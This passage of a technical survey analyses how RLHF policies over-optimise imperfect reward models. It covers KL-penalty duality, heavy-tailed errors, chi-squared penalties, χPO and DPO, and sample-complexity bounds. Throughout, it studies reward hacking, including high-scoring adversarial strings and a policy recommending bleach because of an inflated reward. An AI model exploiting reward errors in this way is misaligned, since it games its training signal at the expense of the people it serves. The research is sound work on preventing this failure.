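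Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that ambiguity aversion is a mistake because it leads to absurd choices over time. In one example, a third of the balls in an urn are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet that pays $10 on red or yellow has an expected value of $6.67 whatever the proportions, while one that pays $10 on black or yellow could have an expected value as low as $3.33, so an ambiguity-averse person prefers the first bet. If this person can learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing, and it isn't, they would switch to the second bet, because the chance of black is at least a third and the chance of red could be zero. Someone who foresees the switch will refuse to learn whether the ball is yellow, even though the information is free.

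Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that refusing information in this case isn't irrational. Information still has positive value for such a person, but refusing it lets them commit to the better plan, and here that commitment is worth more than the information. On this view, anyone who wants to allow for ambiguity aversion in full has to give up either sticking to earlier plans or judging later choices only by what can still happen.

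The objection matters little for a single policy trained on a fixed dataset, since there is no later choice. It matters more for developers who collect new comparisons and retrain. With a worst-case rule, they can end up choosing a policy that they would have rejected before seeing the new data.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that Ellsberg's subjects apply a habit that makes sense when an opponent can manipulate the odds. Reward optimisation looks a little like such an opponent, since it tends to pick answers whose rewards are overestimated. But if the prior is correct, the posterior mean already allows for this, because the chosen answer is on average as good as its posterior mean, however the policy found it. The plug-in policy's failures in the earlier examples are therefore arguments against maximum likelihood, but not necessarily for ambiguity aversion. The better argument for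 a worst-case rule is that nobody knows the correct prior for a neural reward model, and the table shows how much can depend on that prior.

Brown and colleagues use a rule between the two extremes, maximising a weighted average of the mean and the worst cases. In one test, a factory can replace machine parts at a known typical cost or risk rare but very expensive damage. The policy that maximised mean reward never replaced any parts. Putting some weight on the worst 1% of sampled reward functions greatly reduced the largest losses and only slightly lowered the average reward.

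*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) compared a risk-averse policy with one trained on the mean reward, using an 8-billion-parameter language model. The two policies had about the same expected reward, but the risk-averse policy had higher rewards at the lower quantiles, from 5% to 25%. The quantile estimates came from the same reward model used to train both policies, so they would miss any error that this model makes with confidence.

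## Does the usual KL penalty already protect against reward errors?

The standard pipeline takes its reward estimate at face value, yet its policy also solves a worst-case problem. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;=\;\min_{\Delta}\;\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r-\Delta]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\big]\le 1 .$$

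$\Delta(y)$ is the amount by which an imaginary adversary lowers the reward of answer $y$; a negative value means the adversary raises it. Maximising reward minus the KL penalty is therefore the same as maximising worst-case reward over one particular uncertainty set. A maximin method that used this set and no KL penalty would give exactly the plug-in policy.

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derived a version for a single decision in which the adversary incurs an exponential penalty. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the idea to a wide class of penalties and to tasks with many steps. The constraint above comes from Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. They write the penalty weight as 1/β, so their β is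 the inverse of the one used here.

### Why the two problems are the same

For any Δ that meets the constraint, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\frac{\mathbb E_\pi[\Delta]}{\beta}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{\pi}\right]\le\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\le 0 .$$

So no allowed Δ can lower the policy's expected reward by more than β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. The reduction $\Delta(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ lowers it by exactly that much, and it meets the constraint because $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ averages to one under the reference policy. This reduction lowers the reward of answers that the policy gives more often than the reference does, and raises the reward of answers that it gives less often.

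For the plug-in policy, this worst reduction is $\hat r(y)-\beta\log Z$. Subtracting it from $\hat r(y)$ leaves $\beta\log Z$ for every answer. Take the three answers from before, with a reference probability of one third each and β = 0.5:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated reward | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| Plug-in probability | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Worst reduction | −0.19 | −0.39 | 0.31 |
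| Worst-case reward | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

The value 1.19 also equals the policy's expected estimated reward, 1.28, minus its KL penalty, 0.09. Always giving answer 3 would have a higher estimated reward, 1.50, but a worst case of 0.95.

Ortega and Lee point out that one expects equal payoffs at the equilibrium of a game. If one answer still looked better after the adversary's move, the policy would shift towards it. Husain and colleagues prove that the regularised policy is optimal for the worst-case reward. This is true but says little when the policy gives a single answer to a single prompt, since all answers are then equally good under that reward and every policy is optimal for it. The plug-in policy has a higher worst case than any other policy.

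### Which errors the set contains

By Jensen's inequality, the constraint implies that the reference policy's average reward cannot fall. The adversary can lower the rewards of some answers only if it leaves others unchanged or raises them, a trade-off that Brekelmans and colleagues show in pictures of the set. A larger β makes the set larger. Adding a second adversary of the same kind, with coefficient β′, to an existing KL penalty only raises the plug-in policy's KL coefficient to β + β′.

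The set depends only on the reference policy and β. In the rug example, C, the answer that recommends bleach, won four of five comparisons. If it had won 4,000 of 5,000, the estimated reward, the uncertainty set and the policy would be the same, whereas a confidence set would be far smaller. Hahami and colleagues avoid this problem by letting their adversary distort the posterior distribution of each answer's reward, so the adversary cannot change a reward that the data have determined precisely.

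The set may also leave out the error that matters. Within it, an answer's reward can fall by at most $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. For bleach, which has a reference probability of 2%, that limit is 0.39 at β = 0.1, but the estimated reward is too high by 2.39.

This comparison is slightly unfair, because adding a constant to the true reward changes nothing that matters, and a large enough constant brings any reward function into the set. Allowing for the constant gives a bound that holds for every policy and every true reward $r^*$:

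$$\mathbb E_\pi[r^*]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(\hat r-r^*)/\beta}\big].$$

The last term measures the harm from errors in the reward estimate. Whether the KL penalty protects against those errors depends on the size of this term. The duality gives no information about that size, because the identity holds for every $\hat r$, even one chosen at random.

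For the rug, at every β in the earlier table, the bound is below 0.47, the true reward of the reference policy, so it does not even rule out that training lowered the true reward.

### When the price is infinite

The exponential in that term gives rare, large errors a lot of weight. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$, the term is infinite for every β.

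Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this is a real failure and not just a weak bound. With a heavy-tailed estimated reward, some policies have an estimated reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The construction is simple. Pick a threshold $t$ and give answers with rewards above it a share of $10/t$, which adds at least about 10 to the expected reward. The cost depends on how rare such answers are under the reference policy:

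| $t$ | Share in the new policy | KL if the reference share is $t^{-3}$ | KL if the reference share is $e^{-t}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain gets cheaper as the answers get more extreme. With the exponential tail it always costs about 10.

A policy this close to the reference has almost the same true quality as the reference, provided that true quality itself has light tails. The "catastrophic" outcome is then a huge score with no improvement, which is bad but not the same as a model becoming much worse.

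Kwa and colleagues also prove a result in favour of the KL penalty. If the error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without limit as β goes to zero.

They then looked at the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, but its results on random strings of tokens were less clear. A search for high-scoring strings found one with a reward about 2 higher than normal, but with a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. Using that string 1% of the time would add about 13.4 to the KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward. They acknowledge that the search couldn't cover all strings, but this is decent evidence that heavy tails weren't the problem in these models.

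Light-tailed errors aren't enough to prevent over-optimisation, though. Gao and colleagues still observed it, and Kwa and colleagues think the reason is that errors depend on quality. They give an example in which true quality follows a standard normal distribution, the proxy is unbiased at every quality level, and its errors occur only for answers of middling quality. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores eventually picks out middling answers, so true quality ends up no better than average. The rug example has the same problem in a simpler form, because the only answer with an inflated reward is also the worst.

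### Measuring the error with squares

Reward training on comparisons doesn't control the exponential average of the errors. It does control their mean square, at least on answers like those in the data. Suppose the reference policy wrote those answers, and the errors have a root-mean-square size of at most ε under it. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the overestimate for a policy $\pi$, relative to the reference policy, is at most

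$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},\qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]-1 .$$

The chi-squared divergence equals the coverage constant minus one. So a chi-squared penalty also corresponds to an adversary that chooses the reward error, here with a limit on the mean-square error that shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

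The two averages can differ greatly. For example, an answer with a reference probability of 1/1,000 and an error of 1 adds 0.001 to the mean square but about 485,000 to the exponential average at β = 0.05.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their theory of reward hacking on a related idea. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and they say that hacking occurs when optimising it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy has. Let ρ be the correlation and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. Their theorem is

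$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\Big).$$

To see why, we can write the proxy as ρ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a noise term with variance one that is uncorrelated with the true reward. The policy can raise the expected noise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

In the rug example ρ is 0.80. Here is what the two bounds guarantee for the plug-in policies of the standard pipeline:

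| β | True reward guaranteed by the KL bound | Guaranteed by the chi-squared bound | Actual true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | −0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | −0.96 | −0.42 | −0.32 |

Both bounds require the true reward, so nobody could compute them in practice. The chi-squared bound follows the actual damage closely, unlike the KL bound. Replacing β in the exponential with a different number can improve the KL bound, but at β = 0.5 the best choice raises it only to 0.40, still below the reference policy. All four policies in the table come from the standard pipeline's KL penalty, and three of them clearly improve on the reference, so the penalty did protect them, though not for the reason that the duality suggests.

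*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tightens the bound by solving for the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation. It replaces $\chi^2$ by $\chi^2-g^2$, where $g$ is the proxy gain, because the part of the policy's shift that follows the proxy isn't exposed to the noise. With only three answers, the exact worst case is the true reward, so the new bound reproduces the last column of the table. The uncertainty set still depends on the reference policy's probabilities, not on counts, and it allows arbitrarily low rewards for answers that the reference never gives.

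The chi-squared divergence also handles heavy tails. In the earlier construction with a reference share of $t^{-3}$, it rises from about 10,000 at $t=100$ to a million at $t=10{,}000$, while the KL divergence falls towards zero. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limits on Rényi divergences, a family that includes $\log(1+\chi^2)$, keep the expected reward finite under many heavy-tailed distributions where a limit on KL does not.

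### One changed function in the DPO loss

Huang and colleagues argue against relying on the KL penalty when learning from preference data. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, a KL-regularised policy can give an answer up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as often as the reference does. When β is small, the policy can therefore give one overestimated answer most of the time, however rare that answer was in the data. A guarantee on true reward then requires the data to cover every candidate policy well. Raising β prevents this, but it also keeps the policy from using the reliable information in the data.

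Their example has one prompt and four answers, and a dataset of $n$ comparisons between answers from the reference policy:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward under $r_1$ (true) | Reward under $r_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a_0$ | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a_1$ | $1/(2n)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | $1/(2n)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $a_3$ | the rest | 0 | 0 |

With a probability of about 14%, neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit equally well, and maximum likelihood may return the wrong one. No method could find $a_1$ in that case, but always giving $a_0$ would be a safe choice. For $n=1{,}000$ and the wrong reward function, the KL policy and a policy with an added chi-squared penalty compare as follows:

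| β | KL: $a_0$ | KL: $a_2$ | KL plus chi-squared: $a_0$ | KL plus chi-squared: $a_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.026 | 0.86 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.128 | 0.96 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.957 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

At β = 0.05, the KL policy nearly always gives the worthless $a_2$. It also cuts the probability of $a_0$ from 50% to 4%, although $a_0$ is the best answer in the dataset. This may be one reason DPO lowers the probability of winning answers during training.

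The KL policy does reasonably well with β = 0.15, so a single prompt doesn't rule out a well-chosen KL penalty. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt, on which the best answer is only slightly better than the rest and a large β loses that small advantage. They prove that no β does well on both prompts. With constant probability, the loss is at least of order $1/\log n$, while the loss of their method is of order $1/\sqrt n$. At $n=1{,}000$, their lower bound for the larger values of β is only about 0.006 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The proof also depends on a reward class that contains $r_1$ and $r_2$ but not their average, which would have given $a_1$ and $a_2$ the same reward.

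To get their method, χPO, start from the penalised objective with both divergences:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)\right],\qquad f(z)=\tfrac12(z-1)^2+z\log z .$$

The first part of $f$ gives half the chi-squared divergence and the second gives KL. Setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to a constant yields

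$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+\text{a term that depends only on } x,\qquad \phi(z)=f'(z)=z+\log z .$$

DPO has the same formula with $\phi(z)=\log z$, so developers can keep the DPO loss and replace $\log z$ with $z+\log z$. The method also clips the reward difference in the loss to between $-2R$ and $2R$. The KL part is still needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can make some probabilities exactly zero, where the formula fails.

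The extra $z$ makes a large difference for answers that are much more likely under the policy than under the reference model. Suppose that β = 0.05 and that one answer has the same probability under both. For DPO to assign another answer a reward that is higher by 1, it must raise that answer's probability to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times its reference value. With the new function, about 18 times is enough.

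None of this requires a more pessimistic reward estimate. When their policy classes match, DPO and χPO fit the same reward function by maximum likelihood and differ only in how they turn it into a policy. Huang and colleagues also analyse a two-stage version that trains an ordinary reward model and then runs reinforcement learning with a smoothed chi-squared penalty.

Their main theorem assumes that the reference policy wrote the answers in the dataset, that the policy class Π contains the optimal policy for the mixed penalty, and that the reward differences implied by policies in the class are at most $V$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ and a suitable β,

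$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for a given target policy $\pi^*$, where $J$ is true expected reward and $C_{\pi^*}$ is the coverage constant of that policy alone. Unlike the guarantee for RPO's two-stage method, this one doesn't need a convex class. The best β depends on $C_{\pi^*}$, which nobody knows. Setting β in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ works for all target policies at once, but $C_{\pi^*}$ then replaces its square root. The constants are as impractical as RPO's.

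The chi-squared penalty uses the reference policy's probabilities in place of counts, which makes sense if the reference policy wrote the data. With a dataset like UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the answers, the penalty measures distance from the wrong distribution, and it penalizes that distance more strongly than KL does.

### What the experiments show

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. These are the average win rates over three runs, with standard errors between 0.2 and 3.9 points:

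| Passes over the data | χPO, β = 0.05 | DPO, β = 0.05 | χPO, β = 0.005 | DPO, β = 0.005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO and χPO perform about the same at the usual DPO settings of β = 0.05 and one pass over the data. χPO is much better when training goes on too long or β is too small. But comparing them at the same β favours χPO, because its loss contains the whole KL penalty plus a second penalty. A fairer test would tune β separately for each method over a wide range. When β is chosen from only two values, the two methods' best results are 56.5% and 55.8%, a difference well within the noise.

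Laidlaw and colleagues did tune each penalty separately. In their language-model experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one the proxy. The table has the median over five runs at the best coefficient:

| Training | True reward |
| --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

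Nearly all of the protection comes from having a penalty at all. The chi-squared penalty gained slightly more than KL, but the difference was smaller than the spread between the KL runs. Its results also varied less from run to run, which is a more convincing advantage.

In the same experiments, the usual KL penalty on each action failed for a simulated insulin controller. The best policy with this penalty scored −73.4 (in thousands), slightly below the reference policy's −72.6. Small changes to each dose added up to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalising the distribution of states and actions that the controller reaches raised the score to −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared. In that task, the choice of distribution mattered far more than the choice of divergence. The two distributions are the same when a language model gives a single answer to a single prompt, but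 they differ when it works through many steps.

These results support using a KL penalty with a well-chosen β, and show that much depends on that choice. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that a penalty limits how far the policy can move, but the policy still maximises a wrong reward within that limit. It suggests correcting the reward itself, and notes that some recent large-scale training uses no KL penalty. One of its two examples of such training uses rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks, where reward errors are less of a concern, so that example is weak evidence about rewards learned from comparisons.

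The case against KL also depends on judging policies by true reward. If they are judged by regularised value instead, β is fixed in advance as part of the goal, so a large β is no longer a drawback.

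## With fixed data, when does the plug-in policy do as well as a pessimistic one?

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that, for fixed β, the plug-in policy's shortfall in regularised value falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ comparisons. "Greedy sampling" is their name for the standard pipeline. Earlier guarantees for pessimistic methods mostly had the slower rate $1/\sqrt n$. However, the new guarantee includes a factor that grows exponentially in 1/β, so it is much weaker when β is small.

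### Why small reward errors cost so little

Let $J_\beta$ be the regularised value and $\pi^*_\beta$ the policy that maximises it under the true reward. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, writes the shortfall of the plug-in policy as a KL divergence:

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta),$$

averaged over prompts. When the reward error $\hat r-r^*$ is small compared with β, a second-order expansion gives

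$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)\approx\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi^*_\beta}\big(\hat r(y)-r^*(y)\big).$$

Suppose two equally good answers each have a reference probability of one half, and β = 0.5. Overestimating the reward of one answer by 0.1 causes a loss of 0.0025, while overestimating it by 0.05 causes a loss of 0.0006. Halving the error divides the loss by four, so because estimation errors shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, the loss shrinks as $1/n$. By contrast, a policy that always gives the top-scoring answer loses the full 0.1 when it picks an answer that is worse by 0.1.

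The approximation fails once errors are large compared with β. In the rug example, where five comparisons rank the bleach answer C highest, the same faulty estimate lowers regularised value by 0.06 at β = 1 and by 1.47 at β = 0.1.

### The bound for the plug-in policy

Wu and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the reward class contains the true reward. Every policy that could be optimal then gives each answer between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times as often as the reference policy does. Huang and colleagues cite this upper limit as a weakness of the KL penalty when β is small.

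The proof first bounds the shortfall by $1/\beta$ times the mean-square reward error under some policy between the plug-in policy and the optimal one. Comparisons only reveal reward differences, so Wu and colleagues subtract the average error under the reference policy, which changes neither policy. They then replace the unknown in-between policy with the reference policy, at a cost that depends on $e^{1/\beta}$, and replace the reference policy with the data, at the cost of a coverage constant $C$. Maximum likelihood controls the error that is left. For a reward class with $N$ functions, the plug-in policy comes within ε of the best regularised value, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once

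$$n\;\ge\;\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\;\frac{C\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The constant $C$ compares the data with the reference policy. If the reference policy wrote both answers in every comparison, $C$ is about 1.

| β | Leading factor in the theorem | The same with $e^{1/\beta}$ for $e^{2/\beta}$ | Comparisons in the two-answer example below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 120 | 44 | 1 |
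| 0.5 | 1,800 | 240 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 million | 12,000 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 3.6 million | 11,000 |
| 0.05 | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 240 million |

Real datasets can meet the bound at β = 1 but not at β = 0.1. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) note in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that standard implementations set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If rewards span a range $R$ instead of 1, the exponent becomes $2R/\beta$.

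Part of the factor is slack. Only one of the two answers changes its distribution in the replacement step, so a single $e^{1/\beta}$ is enough there, which gives the third column. (The constants are approximate in any case, because another step uses $2e$ where its square belongs.)

Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the exponential dependence is necessary, but a small example suggests that some of it is. Suppose a good answer has reward 1 and a bad one 0, and the reference policy gives the bad one with probability $p=e^{-1/\beta}$. The reference policy generates both responses in each of $1/(2p)$ comparisons, so about one comparison pairs the good answer with the bad one. There is a 10% chance that exactly one comparison does so and the bad answer wins it. Maximum likelihood then puts the bad answer's reward 1 above the good one's, the largest gap the class allows, and the plug-in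 policy gives the bad answer half the time.

At β = 0.1, this can happen with 11,000 comparisons, and the plug-in policy then falls 0.93 short of the best possible value of about 1. A pessimistic method would discount a single win and almost always give the good answer.

The example establishes an initial requirement of order $e^{1/\beta}$ comparisons. The theorem requires more, because it multiplies this factor by $1/\varepsilon$. Once the data contain many comparisons of every answer that the policy could favor, the variance formula applies, and it involves only answers that the optimal policy gives.

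### How pessimism removes the in-between policy

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, study a pessimistic method for the same objective. In their main setting the reference policy wrote the answers and the learner observes noisy rewards directly; they extend the results to comparisons in an appendix. Their algorithm fits the reward by least squares, subtracts a penalty from each answer, and uses the closed-form policy for the lowered reward. The penalty is

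$$\Gamma(x,y)=c_n\,\sup_{g,h}\frac{|g(x,y)-h(x,y)|}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(g-h)^2]}},$$

where $g$ and $h$ range over the reward class and $c_n$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. It is large if two reward functions could nearly agree on the data and still disagree about this answer. With a single prompt and a separate reward for every answer, the supremum is $1/\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. With linear rewards, the formula becomes the penalty of Jin and colleagues.

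The analysis starts from the same inequality as the one for the plug-in policy. Let $\Delta=\hat r-r^*$ be the reward error. Then for some unknown γ between 0 and 1,

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\frac1\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\gamma}[\Delta^2],\qquad \pi_\gamma\propto\pi^*_\beta\,e^{\gamma\Delta/\beta}.$$

The in-between policy $\pi_\gamma$ is the source of the trouble, because it favours overestimated answers and may give them far more often than the data do. As γ increases, the mean-square error changes at the rate

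$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\gamma}[\Delta^2]=\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\gamma}(\Delta,\Delta^2).$$

Under pessimism, Δ is zero or negative for every answer, so Δ² falls as Δ rises and the covariance cannot be positive. The mean-square error is therefore largest at γ = 0, where $\pi_\gamma$ is the optimal policy, so the data only have to cover that policy.

The effect is large in the rug example at β = 0.1, where the estimate for C is 2.39 too high. The mean-square error is about $5\times10^{-10}$ under the optimal policy, which almost never recommends bleach, but 3.8 under the plug-in policy. If the estimate for C were 2.39 too low instead, the mean-square error would be even smaller under the plug-in policy than under the optimal policy.

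With pessimism, the number of observations needed is of order $D^2_*\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$, without the factor $e^{2/\beta}$. Here $D^2_*$ is the average, over the optimal policy's answers, of the squared supremum in the penalty.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that every method needs on the order of

$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon},\,\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\}\,C_*\log N$$

observations on some problem, where $C_*$ is the largest ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy. The first expression in the braces is the smaller one only when ε is below β, so the fast rate requires an accuracy finer than the KL coefficient. For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 the minimum is 1,000, against 10,000 for the slow rate. With β = 0.01 the two are equal.

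The lower bound holds for values of $C_*$ up to $e^{1/(4\beta)}$, so pessimism can't remove an exponential factor that comes from the optimal policy. In the two-answer example, $C_*$ is about 1 because the reference policy nearly always gives the good answer already. If the rare answer were the good one, no method could reliably find it from so few comparisons. The upper and lower bounds use slightly different measures of coverage, and Zhao and colleagues do not close that gap.

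### A penalty that needs neither pessimism nor coverage

The KL penalty averages $f(z)=z\log z$ over the reference policy's answers, where $z$ is the ratio of the policy to the reference. Its curvature is $1/z$, which is small where the policy makes an answer much more likely than the reference does. Zhao and colleagues replace $f$ with functions whose curvature never falls below some α, such as $f(z)=\alpha(z-1)^2/2$, which gives a chi-squared penalty. For these penalties, the plug-in policy needs only on the order of $\log N/(\alpha\beta\varepsilon)$ observations, with no coverage constant, and no method can do better in general.

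The chi-squared policy is $\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big(1+(\hat r(y)-\lambda)/(\alpha\beta)\big)$, or zero where that is negative, with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. If an answer has a reference probability of 1 in 1,000, and α = 1 and β = 0.1, raising its estimated reward by 1 adds at most one percentage point to its probability. With a KL penalty and equal rewards for all other answers, the same increase raises its probability from 0.1% to 96%. Under the chi-squared policy, a reward error on an answer therefore matters only in proportion to the answer's reference probability, and data from the reference policy control errors weighted in this way.

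The guarantee is for regularised value, which includes the chi-squared penalty. The policy that maximises this value also stays close to the reference policy, so it is easier for the plug-in policy to match. When Huang and colleagues use a chi-squared penalty to get a guarantee on true reward, their bound again depends on the coverage of the target policy.

### Bandit and MNIST experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested these rates in three settings. In the setting with two possible answers, they plotted the shortfall against the number of observations on log-log axes, averaging 100 trials per point. The fitted slopes were close to −1, as the $1/n$ rate implies, for both the pessimistic method with a KL penalty and the plug-in method with a chi-squared penalty. Changing the reference policy affected the KL results but not the chi-squared results.

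They then used linear rewards and three reference policies, one uniform and two that put most of their probability on the worst answers. The gap between the three persisted under the KL penalty as the data grew, but the curves nearly coincided under the chi-squared penalty once there were enough data. The third test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a uniform reference policy and one that chose the same action more than half the time. The KL results differed considerably at small sample sizes but converged at larger ones, and the chi-squared results converged sooner.

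These experiments support the claims about rates and coverage, but they don't compare the pessimistic and plug-in policies under the same KL penalty. Wu and colleagues' simulations also all collect new data as they run. The answer to this section's question therefore rests on theory.

### Why the plug-in policy can both succeed and fail

Zhu and colleagues' four-answer counterexample and Wu and colleagues' theorem use different measures of success. The counterexample uses true reward with no KL penalty, which corresponds to letting β go to zero. In that limit, Wu and colleagues' bound is infinite.

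A KL-regularised policy can still come with a guarantee on true reward. For any target policy π,

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r^*]-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r^*]\;\le\;\big[J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To bring the right side down to ε, suppose we allow ε/2 for each part. If the target's KL divergence from the reference policy is $K$, then β can be at most $\varepsilon/(2K)$. Putting this into the theorem gives

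$$n\;\ge\;\frac{24K}{\varepsilon^2}\,e^{4K/\varepsilon+1}\,C\log(N/\delta),$$

which is exponential in $1/\varepsilon$. For $K=1$, the factor in front of $C$ is about $8\times10^{11}$ at ε = 0.2 and $1.5\times10^{21}$ at ε = 0.1. The pessimistic bound becomes $4KD^2_*/\varepsilon^2$ times a logarithm, so the corresponding factors are 100 and 400. That is the ordinary $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate of pessimistic methods, and the fast rate has disappeared.

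A developer could keep β larger and accept the KL term as a permanent loss, but in Huang and colleagues' two-prompt example, a β large enough for one prompt is too large for the other.

The theorems also differ in their coverage conditions. Wu and colleagues describe theirs as single-policy coverage, because $C$ refers only to the reference policy. But data that cover the reference policy also cover every candidate policy up to a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, and the bound in the proof includes that factor. In the four-answer counterexample, even $C$ is infinite for any reference policy that sometimes gives the best answer, because that answer never appears in a comparison.

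The constant $C$ hides something similar in the rug data. The reference policy gives bleach 2% of the time, so if it had written all the answers, bleach would have appeared in about 40 of the 1,005 comparisons instead of five. It would then almost never have ranked first.

Kang's own theorem seems even harder to reconcile with the counterexample, because both measure the true reward of the single answer that the fitted reward ranks highest, without a KL term. Kang assumes that under every reward function in the class, the best answer leads all others by at least a fixed margin. With this assumption and some technical conditions, Kang proves that the expected loss falls as $e^{-cn}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so an accuracy of ε takes only on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss can stay above 0.1 for any $n$.

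Both results hold because Kang fixes the reference policy and the reward class and then lets the data grow, while Zhu and colleagues choose a new dataset for each $n$, in which the crucial pair always appears exactly once. The constant $c$ can also be tiny. If an answer has a reference probability of one in a million and its own free reward, there is an 82% chance that 100,000 comparisons will not include it, and the exponential guarantee becomes useful only after a few million.

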